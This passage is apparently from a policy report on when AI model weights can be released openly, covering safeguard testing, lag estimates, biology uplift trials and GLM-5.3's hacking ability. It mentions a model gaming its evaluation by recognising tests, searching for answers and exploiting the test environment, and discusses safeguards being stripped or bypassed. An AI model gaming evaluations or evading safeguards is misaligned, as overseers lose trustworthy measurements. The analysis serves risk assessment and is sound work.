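Reliable safeguards in the weights would let a developer publish a more capable model in two ways. First, they would stop some of the harm the model could add. In the invented example used earlier, an unrestricted model may raise an attack's chance of success from 0.1% to no more than 0.15%. If safeguards stopped half of the added harm, the developer could publish a model that would raise the chance to 0.2% without them. If they stopped 80%, that limit would be 0.35%. The safeguards would have to keep stopping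 that share of the harm for as long as the model stays dangerous, even when people modify it.

Filtering could also separate dangerous abilities from useful ones. A model that was excellent at law, translation and engineering but had almost no knowledge of virology could stay below a fixed biological threshold while its general ability kept rising. Testers would have to give it a search tool and relevant documents, since an attacker would do the same. Filtering seems likely to work poorly for hacking, so if it worked well for biology, hacking ability would become the limit on what developers could publish.

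### Signs that a test was too weak

A developer's safety report can contain many pages of scores and still provide little support for publishing the weights. Some weaknesses are visible from the report itself:

- The testers counted refusals as failures, or reported only how often the model refused. The score then says little about what the model could do once modified.
- They tested the model only through a hosted service. This can't show the effect of further training, even if the provider turned its filters off.
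- They didn't state a budget, or chose one far below what a plausible attacker could spend. A reader can't tell what "we tried to remove the safeguards" means without knowing how hard they tried.
- Scores were still rising when they stopped adding attempts, computing or training. A level result is more reassuring, though someone may still find a better method.
- Every model scored close to zero or close to the maximum. OpenAI's simulated networks had this problem, since a test that nobody passes can't show whether a model just missed or never came close.
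- The margin of error was wider than the distance to the threshold. Some of OpenAI's hacking results were uncertain by several percentage points, so a model two points below a limit could easily have been above it.
- The model recognised the tests or found shortcuts, and the testers didn't check how this affected the scores. Concordia AI did check, and also saw its subject search for answers directly and exploit weaknesses in the testing environment.
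- The results arrived after the decision. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on July 8, 2026, three weeks after Z.ai had published the weights. The assessment could still help defenders prepare, but by then nobody could use it to stop the release.

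## Measuring how far unrestricted models trail

Testing a model without its safeguards can show how close it comes to a fixed threshold. A relative threshold also requires measuring how far the model trails restricted ones. Published estimates of that gap for 2026 range from two to seven months, partly because researchers measured different abilities and partly because they used different end dates.

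### Lag and gap

The gap is the difference in score between the best restricted model and the best unrestricted one on a given day. The lag is a length of time: how long ago the best restricted model had the score that the best unrestricted model has now. The speed of progress links the two:

lag in years ≈ gap in points ÷ points the best restricted models gain per year

Epoch AI found that the top score on its general index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Models without this ability gained 6 points a year. A 7-point gap therefore means a lag of six months at the faster pace and 14 months at the slower one.

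In hacking too, the gap in ability that a given lag produces depends on how fast models improve. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a study by Lyptus Research that measures models by how long a person would need to do the tasks they can manage. The length of those tasks has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024. The study puts open models about 5.7 months behind, so at the recent pace the best restricted models can manage tasks about twice as long. At the slower pace, a twofold gap would have meant a lag of almost ten months.

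The lag can therefore shorten because restricted models are improving faster, even if unrestricted models aren't getting any closer in ability. A relative threshold that requires unrestricted models to stay 7 points behind gives defenders six months when models improve by 14 points a year, but only three months if they improve twice as fast. A threshold meant to give defenders time should be set in months.

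Differences in percentage scores can also mislead, especially when scores are close to 100%. On the scale that NIST (2026) uses to compare American and Chinese models, a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. A model that solves half the tasks would solve about 91% after gaining 400 points, and about 99% after gaining 400 more. The second gain adds only about eight percentage points, although it is as large as the first on NIST's scale.

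### The lag on release day and the lag today

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that scores models from different years on one scale. For each major open-weight model, Raschka looked back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available restricted model had scored at least as high.

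Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a stronger open-weight model, and then it drops. By December 3 it had grown to 93 days. Amazon published Ergo on December 1, but Ergo was 175 days behind on release and weaker than Kimi, so it didn't shorten the overall lag.

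Suppose a new leading open-weight model appears every four months, and each is two months behind when it comes out. The lag then grows from two months at each release to six months just before the next, with an average of four. Three researchers could correctly report lags of two, four and six months, depending on whether they measured at a release, averaged over time or measured just before the next release.

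The release-day figure is the right measure of the head start because it shows how long an ability existed only in restricted models. Nobody gained extra time to prepare for what Kimi can do during the 29 days after its release, though defenders had more time with better restricted models. The leader on December 3, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 against Kimi's 337, and that time will count towards the lag of whichever open-weight model eventually reaches 368.

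### Measuring the lag in hacking

AISI based its July 2026 estimate of four to seven months on two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, working out what a program does without its source code, or breaking weak cryptography. Of these, 18 suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and eight an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task, each of up to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text).

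GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier, in February. Their performance was similar at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is a little under seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at hacking even when it was new. The upper figure of seven months therefore describes GLM-5.2, and V4-Pro was further behind on this test.

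AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight because it has only a few. The networks also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results show how far each model can get against a passive target.

Barry's October estimate for Epoch AI, six to seven months, comes from a hacking version of the company's index. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), this index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores in the October 23 issue of *The Epoch Brief*:

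| Model | Released | Hacking score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (restricted) | March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | August 2026 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 (restricted) | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (restricted) | April 2026 | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (restricted) | By October 2026 | 171 |

GLM-5.3 falls between the restricted models of March and April, six to seven months before Barry's October estimate. But its weights had been public since about the end of August, and counting to then gives a lag of roughly five to six months, which is within AISI's range. The October figure is therefore not evidence that unrestricted models had fallen further behind since July.

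Lyptus Research's estimate of 5.7 months also fits, but the three estimates aren't fully independent. Epoch AI's index includes results from AISI's tasks and simulated attacks, and from two benchmarks that Lyptus ran. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

### Measuring the lag in general ability

Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the leading restricted models since January, with a gap of 8 points. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on the general index and looked for the most recent date on which the leading restricted model wasn't significantly better.

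To decide what counted as significantly better, they recalculated the index many times, using a new random sample of the benchmark results each time. They counted the open-weight model as having caught up with an older restricted model if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. If they had instead required its main score to be higher, the average lag would have been six months. The rough formula supports the longer figure, since a gap of 8 points at 14 points a year is almost seven months. The generous 5% test still has some merit for setting a release threshold, because under it a model counts as equally dangerous unless there is good evidence that it is weaker.

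Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true difference may be larger than its estimate. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise public scores. Leading companies also don't always release their most capable models.

Uncertainty about a single model's score can change its estimated lag by months. The index gives Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 a score of 157.3, with a 90% interval from 154.7 to 159.7. Restricted models had passed the low end of that interval in December 2025 and the high end in April 2026. Kimi K3's weights were due by July 27, 2026, so it could have been about three to seven and a half months behind. Raschka's estimate for the same model, based on a different index, is 95 days.

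Even a precise measure of Kimi K3's general ability would have been a poor guide to its hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly less capable at hacking than the most recent frontier models. A developer who relied on the general index would have overestimated how close it was to the frontier in hacking, the domain where it could do harm.

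### Whether the lag is shrinking

| Estimate | Ability | What it counts to | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Average over January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average over January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | Release day, November 4, 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
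| AISI, earlier tests | Hacking | Models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | Release days in April and June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | Mid-October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The rows measure different things, so the last column doesn't show a trend. The best evidence of change is AISI's pair of figures, because one organisation tested both generations of models. These figures suggest that the lag in hacking was shorter in mid-2026 than in most of 2025. But the newer figure is based on only two open-weight models and can't show what happened afterwards.

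Epoch AI's general estimate of the lag rose from three months to four, but the earlier figure is an average over almost three years and the later one over only five months. Lags can vary by much more than one month over a few years. In a separate comparison by country, which includes restricted Chinese models, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by between four and 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven.

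Raschka's release-day figures don't fall steadily either. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and the later Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) attributes the swings to three eras in the history of language models: early scaling, reasoning, and models that act as agents. Each era began when a leading company made an advance that put it well ahead. Other developers then worked out what it had done, sometimes by training on its model's outputs, and the gap shrank until the next advance.

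They also find that in each era, open models have taken half as long as in the previous one to match the era's first restricted model. This catch-up time differs from the lag in the table. By the time an open model matches the first reasoning model, for example, the leading companies may have released several better ones, so the catch-up time can halve while the distance to the current frontier stays the same. The catch-up time may be more useful for a capability threshold, because the danger often begins with the first model that can do something new.

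### What the figures leave out

An average lag hides differences between skills, even within hacking. Axios reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, ahead of the restricted Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But it trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests the harder task of building an attack. Epoch AI suspects that the best models are already close to the highest meaningful score on CyberGym, which would hide most of the difference between them.

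Irregular found a similar split in GLM-5.2, which was comparable to restricted models on short tasks but couldn't complete any of the long attack scenarios. The lag that matters depends on the attacker. A skilled hacker who can plan an operation and needs help only with individual steps gets most of the benefit as soon as an unrestricted model is good at short tasks, where AISI's tests showed a lag of four months. A novice who needs the model to run the whole attack has to wait longer.

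Testers may also get less out of an open-weight model than an attacker would. AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimated such models because it made no special effort to improve their results. A larger token budget alone can make a big difference. In the Lyptus study, raising GPT-5.3-Codex's budget from two million tokens to ten million increased the length of the tasks it could manage from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that gain equals about ten months of progress, more than the whole lag. A comparison that gave restricted models a large token budget and open-weight models a small one could easily double the apparent lag.

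AISI's main comparison gives both models the same number of tokens, but an attacker probably cares more about money. A full run of the 32-step attack cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. AISI also compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair could solve every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro.

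At those prices, an attacker could make almost 45 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. A model that is months behind when both get the same number of attempts may therefore be much closer when both get the same budget. But these are the developers' advertised prices, and someone running the weights privately would pay for hardware instead.

Hardware adds a further delay for ordinary users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year.

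Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would lengthen the lag but not the time defenders have to prepare. Using the wrong version of a model in the comparison can also distort the result. Some testers found GPT-5.5 close in hacking ability to an early internal version of Mythos Preview, but the version that defenders received in April was much stronger.

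Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in hacking ability, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. If unrestricted models had continued to follow that trend with a lag of four to seven months, they would have needed 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview.

The length of the lag depends on how "the same level" is defined. Fasano and colleagues put GLM-5.3 in the same class as Mythos Preview because it too can build complete attacks on its own, which makes the lag just under five months. By score, GLM-5.3 was still five points behind in October, so the lag for Mythos Preview's full ability had already passed six months and had not ended. Estimates based only on models that have caught up leave out unfinished lags like this one, so they may make catching up look faster than it is.

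For a given harm, a model's ability to build complete attacks is a better standard than its benchmark scores. Attackers don't need a model that equals Mythos Preview on every benchmark if a slightly weaker one can already do what they want.

### Counting the lag for a threshold

A lag measured in one domain can't safely be applied to another. AISI says its results support no conclusions about abilities other than hacking. Setting a threshold for biological weapons requires a separate comparison, and the general index is a poor substitute because it mixes in abilities such as mathematics and ordinary programming.

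The lag depends as much on the starting date as on the domain, and because defenders got access at different times, a single figure would have been wrong for most of them. For the roughly 50 organisations that received Mythos Preview on April 7, the lag before GLM-5.3's release was almost five months. The 150 or so that Anthropic invited in early June had less than three months, even if they got access immediately. Organisations outside the programme could use GPT-5.5 from April 23, about four months before GLM-5.3's release. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than GLM-5.3 but was much weaker than Mythos Preview at building attacks.

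Governments and defenders have to plan using estimates of the lag, but a developer deciding whether to publish a particular model can calculate it more exactly because it chooses the release date. Suppose its model matches a restricted one that defenders received four months ago, and they halve the remaining weaknesses every three months. By the formula used earlier, they need ten months from receiving the restricted model to reduce the weaknesses to a tenth. Publishing now would leave them six months short, even if the industry's average lag were a year.

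## What is known about help with biological and chemical weapons

Most arguments for a fixed threshold come from biology, where a handful of people could kill a very large number and a head start of a few months does little to help defenders. Researchers trying to set such a threshold have a lot of evidence about how well models answer biology questions, but much less about what people can do in a laboratory with a model's help.

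Safety policies usually treat chemical and biological weapons together, but the threshold for chemical weapons could reasonably be higher. A poison doesn't spread from one victim to the next, so an attacker needs more material to kill more people. There is less evidence about chemical weapons, and all the trials below concern biology.

### What models know

The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology laboratories, such as working out why an experiment failed, and excludes explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists several statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects all the true ones and no false ones. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on questions from their own specialities.

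People can now also download models that outscore the experts. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for 13 open-weight models, including Beam, the company's first release. The expert scores are only a rough guide, because on some tests the experts answered only the questions in their own field.

| Test | Expert reference | Beam | Best of the 13 open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
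| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% |
| World-Class Biology | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text questions only | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31% | 61% | 61% |

On the last test, which covers pathogens that worry biosecurity experts, even the weakest of the 13 models scored 48.3%. Reflection AI also gave the unmodified models 398 high-risk biology requests that a model should refuse when they come from an ordinary user. Ten of the 13 refused at most 35.9% of the time, while Beam had the second-highest refusal rate, at 64.6%.

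A few years ago, a poor score on such a test was decent evidence that a model was safe. Now that almost every serious model beats the experts, a developer learns very little from a good score, since it doesn't show that the model could help an untrained person complete real laboratory work. The harder questions may still be informative. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks no longer distinguish between models, but that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risk.

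### What novices can do at a computer

A more direct test is to give people a model and see how much better they do. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten of them, from non-scientific backgrounds, answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI models and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 could program, and typically did one long design task each, with or without models. The models dated from mid-2025 and included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

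Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, the novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet. But according to *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, models raised novices' accuracy only from about 5% to 17%, so novices with models were still wrong about five times in six.

The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that people had not yet learned to get the most out of them. Novices could therefore get more help from the same models as they learn to use them better. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the companies' safeguards, so at least in mid-2025, those safeguards were weaker in this domain than the developers intended.

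Reflection AI ran a smaller trial before releasing Beam. It gave 20 people without scientific training five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, and a specialist graded the plans. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The Beam group averaged 0.4 and the Kimi group averaged 6.6, but a single Kimi user, who scored 56, accounted for about 85% of that group's total.

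Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help. That is probably right for the typical participant, but it is less certain for the risk of catastrophe, which depends on the rare person who does well. Ten people per group are far too few to estimate how rare that person is. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show what either model adds to an internet search. Beam's refusals may explain part of its low score.

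### What novices can do in a laboratory

The most direct evidence comes from a trial by the nonprofit Active Site, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked four hours every weekday for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, without human guidance, on five tasks. Three of these were the core steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

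The models were the best that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered at the time, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology switched off. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The models seem to have helped with parts of the work. With models, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

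In the estimate by Righetti, who is also one of the trial's senior authors, AI starts to change the risk once it raises novices' success rate by 10 percentage points. The trial's counts give a rough 95% interval for the models' effect on the success rate, from a 10-point decrease to a 7-point increase. Mid-2025 models were therefore probably below that threshold, at least for these participants in the time they had.

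The result surprised people who study the subject. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict it. Their median guess was that 12% would succeed without models and 27% with them. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants may also have used the models badly. Two in five never uploaded a photo of their work, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

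Later analysis suggests that a lack of bench skill explains less of the novices' poor results than it first appeared. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In one task, people had to choose the right materials and method on a computer before starting the bench work. The original paper counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right materials, and only 12 of them finished, which made the bench work look like the obstacle. But many had also asked for wrong materials and then used them. Only 29 started the bench work with a combination that could have succeeded, and 12 of those 29 (41%) finished.

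Bad advice from the models caused much of the trouble, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. If all 60 people who reached this stage had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That is an upper estimate, since the people who chose correctly were probably more able to begin with, and it covers only one of the three tasks. But it is a good reason not to assume that the 2025 result applies to the models of late 2026.

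### Claude Opus 4 and its successors

In May 2025, just before the laboratory trial began, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model could help people with basic technical training make such weapons, and its policy treated that as enough reason for the safeguards, even though it had not shown that the model could do so. According to Zhang and colleagues, one reason Anthropic could not rule this out was a set of trials in which novices with the model did notably better at planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Trials of this kind had typically involved only eight to ten people.

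Opus 4, without the filters, was also one of the models that Active Site's novices used. In hindsight, it gave them little help in finishing the work, but Anthropic was right to add safeguards based on what it knew at the time. If the concern proved unfounded, Anthropic would lose some money and annoy some biologists, and it could relax the safeguards later. An open-weight developer in the same position would have to give up the release, so the same evidence can justify adding safeguards to a hosted model without settling whether to release the weights of an equally capable one.

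Anthropic is less tentative in its later reports. It now uses two levels much like the older CBRN-3 and CBRN-4. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers replacing the rare expertise needed for novel ones.

- In June 2026 Anthropic put Mythos 5 at CB-1 and below CB-2, but called the second judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. It thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.
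- In July Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities too.
- In September Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, placed it at CB-1 and, with some uncertainty, below CB-2.

These judgements rest largely on red-teaming, in which people try to get dangerous help from a model and specialists assess what they get. In an outside review of the September decision, MCNAIR notes that fewer than ten experts may have taken part, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. Red-teaming can reveal strategic mistakes that a multiple-choice test would miss, but with so few people, one different expert could have changed the conclusion. The participants also didn't have to make anything work in a laboratory.

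### Open-weight models at the same level

Open-weight models have almost certainly passed Opus 4, because it is a year and a half old and every estimate of the general lag is much shorter than that. It is less clear whether they match the models that Anthropic places at CB-1. Kimi K3.1 Pro equals Claude Fable 5.1 on Raschka's general measure, but its biological ability could be lower, and only a direct comparison would show whether it is.

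So anyone can probably download a model about as capable in biology as some that Anthropic would offer only under special safeguards. No mass-casualty attack has followed, but such attacks are so rare that their absence is very weak evidence that the safeguards were unnecessary. By Righetti's central estimates, AI help raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1%. Someone who starts out considering the two figures equally likely should still give the higher one a probability of 49.8% after a year without an epidemic. Counting attacks that don't cause an epidemic helps only a little, because the same estimates imply a yearly chance of about 5% for any attack, even with AI help. Five years without an attack would lower the 50% to about 45%.

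Evidence of people trying to get this help would be more useful, but almost all of it comes from hosted models. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases, which Anthropic made public in September, of scientists using Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons development. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, an explainer for policymakers, points out that private use of a downloaded model leaves no such records. We would therefore expect to know of no cases involving open-weight models, whether or not people were misusing them.

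People can learn more from the next few years if they write down beforehand what an attack would probably look like. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Casper and three co-authors published in October 2026, assumes that such an attack has happened and works backwards to its causes, which are mistakes by AI developers, by the distributors of their models and by governments. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about the first major AI-enabled attack with cyber, biological or chemical means. Such predictions can't show how likely an attack is. They will be useful after the first one, because people trying to work out whether an open release, a failed safeguard or something else led to it will be inclined to find whatever they already believed.

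### Whether skill and materials still stand in the way

Sceptics doubt that better advice changes much. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, argues that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt, and that many of the feared uses of AI remain hypothetical. Someone who wants to kill people has simpler means than a virus. Biologists add that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by practice and can't easily write down. Active Site's result is consistent with both arguments.

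The argument about preference is strong, but it concerns how many people would try, and Righetti already assumes that number is tiny. Having few attempts lowers the risk for every model equally, but it doesn't show that a model that makes each attempt more likely to succeed is safe.

*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. It estimates that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques within days under supervision or weeks without it, but needs weeks to months to learn to follow a procedure in the right order, and years to learn to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented. The paper accepts that this last skill is a real barrier, but argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, which American universities teach to well over 100,000 biology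 graduates a year.

The trial gives this reply some unexpected support. Five people with almost no experience completed all three core tasks within eight weeks, without a teacher or AI. If about one novice in 15 can do that, the need for tacit knowledge slows people down but doesn't stop them. But the trial also removed much of the difficulty. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and every material they needed, some of the tasks were easier than the real ones, and nobody had to join the steps into a complete project or hide it from the police.

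Materials are probably the better barrier, since sellers of synthetic DNA can refuse dangerous orders however capable AI models are. But AI may help buyers evade this screening. In a simulation by Reflection AI, the best open-weight model averaged 46% on a test of getting past such checks. The test had only ten cases, other AI models graded it, and nobody placed a real order, so the result is weak evidence about actual sellers. Still, it suggests that anyone setting a threshold shouldn't assume that screening will stay as effective as it is today.

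Most of this dispute is about novices, but trained people may matter more. They already have the hands-on skill, so advice and design work may be what they lack. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes AI agents that do some biological design work on their own, letting experts test far more designs than before. Anthropic's concern about Mythos 5 was also about well-resourced groups. METR wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, but concedes that these will be substantially harder because experts are difficult to recruit and success at something new is difficult to define.

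### Results that would move the threshold

On present evidence, the biological capability limit for open release should be above the models of mid-2025, which gave novices little measurable help in finishing laboratory work, and below Mythos 5. The best open-weight models of late 2026 probably fall between the two. Knowledge tests can't show whether these models exceed the limit, and the laboratory results above don't cover them.

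A repeat of Active Site's trial with current models would do the most to narrow that range. The median forecaster surveyed by Parry and colleagues first put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, then lowered it to 0.2% after seeing the 2025 result. The estimate would rise to 0.7% if a new trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without, and to 1.3% if half succeeded with models. The forecasters' median prediction for the success rate with models in a repeat was 7% in 2026, rising to 11% by 2030, but they made it before the reanalysis showed how much of the failure came from bad advice.

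A result near 25%, or a clear gain for trained biologists, would justify a ceiling below the models in that trial. The ceiling could rise if people who had practised with modified 2026 models still did no better than people without them. Showing this would take a larger trial, since the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between 15% and 5% success rates requires about 140 people in each group, nearly twice as many as Active Site had. Universal screening of DNA orders would also raise the ceiling.

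Such trials are also slow. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run, and four new frontier models launched while it was under way. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, alongside quicker tests of each new model. This can work for hosted models, because a company that gets a bad result can tighten its safeguards afterwards. METR acknowledges that this approach fails for irreversible releases.

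Open-weight developers therefore need the trial's result before they release a model, and the practical way to get it is to run the trial on a restricted model of similar ability as soon as one exists. Even then, the results would have to come out faster. Active Site's participants finished in August 2025 and the paper came out the following February, a delay about as long as the time by which unrestricted models lag behind restricted ones.

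## What happened after a model with strong hacking ability was released openly

Hacking provides evidence that biology doesn't, because a model with strong hacking ability has already been released openly. In April 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and limited it to vetted defenders. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to it on some tests in August, and anyone has been able to download GLM-5.3 since about August 28. If Mythos Preview was above a sensible threshold for open release, some of the harm that the threshold was meant to prevent should have appeared since then.

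### How close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos Preview

According to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Mythos Preview could find complex software flaws, but Anthropic was more concerned that it could turn flaws into the parts of an attack and join those parts into a complete one. A later model therefore tests Anthropic's decision only if it can also build attacks.

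Z.ai's own scores show how different the two skills are. A news report by Baptista and Chen compares GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, a newer model that Anthropic also restricts to vetted organisations.

| Z.ai's test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws and confirming that they are real (CyberGym) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| Turning flaws into working attacks (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
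| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them, and the gap grew with more time. Between the second hour and the sixth, GLM-5.3 completed another 25 tasks and Mythos 5 completed another 66. GLM-5.3 probably did the easier tasks quickly and then got stuck.

GLM-5.3 came much closer to matching the older Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's assessment of September 29, Fasano and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on a web browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. If both models had 410 attempts, their success rates were 12% and 14%, a difference that chance alone could easily explain. The models may still differ, because with so few successes, Mythos Preview's true rate could be anywhere from about 20% lower than GLM-5.3's to 60% higher.

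Other evaluators also found a large advance over earlier open models:

- CAISI published its assessment on September 17. According to Fasano and colleagues, it found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking.
- Irregular saw GLM-5.3 complete three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, as AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports. This was Irregular's best result for an open model. GLM-5.2 had completed none of the company's long scenarios.
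- Japan's AI Safety Institute found on October 30 that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this subject. It sells restricted models that compete with GLM-5.3, which is cheap, and it could gain customers and favourable regulation if people believe open models are dangerous. CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China in AI, and Z.ai had its own reason to advertise high scores. But these organisations would gain from different conclusions, and they agree that GLM-5.3 was much better at hacking than earlier open models, so that finding seems solid.

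The evidence that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview at building attacks is weaker, since it comes mainly from Anthropic's browser test. GLM-5.3 scores slightly below Mythos Preview in overall hacking ability on the index that Barry used. Anthropic also judges that the release significantly increases the abilities available to malicious actors, though it acknowledges that defenders can benefit too. This judgment is partly a forecast of what people will do, so testing a model can't confirm it.

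Anthropic's stake in the results is most direct in its comparison of safeguards. Fasano and colleagues found that the simple techniques that usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards failed against Anthropic's Claude models. The difference matters little for a downloaded model, because users can remove its safeguards. Better refusals in GLM-5.3 would mainly have affected people who used it through a hosted service.

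Z.ai treated the danger as temporary, restricting GLM-5.3 only for the two weeks before it published the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Z.ai also released OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws, according to a Wired story on traeai. Defenders therefore got a cheap new tool at about the same time as attackers, which makes the effect of the release harder to predict.

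### What people expected

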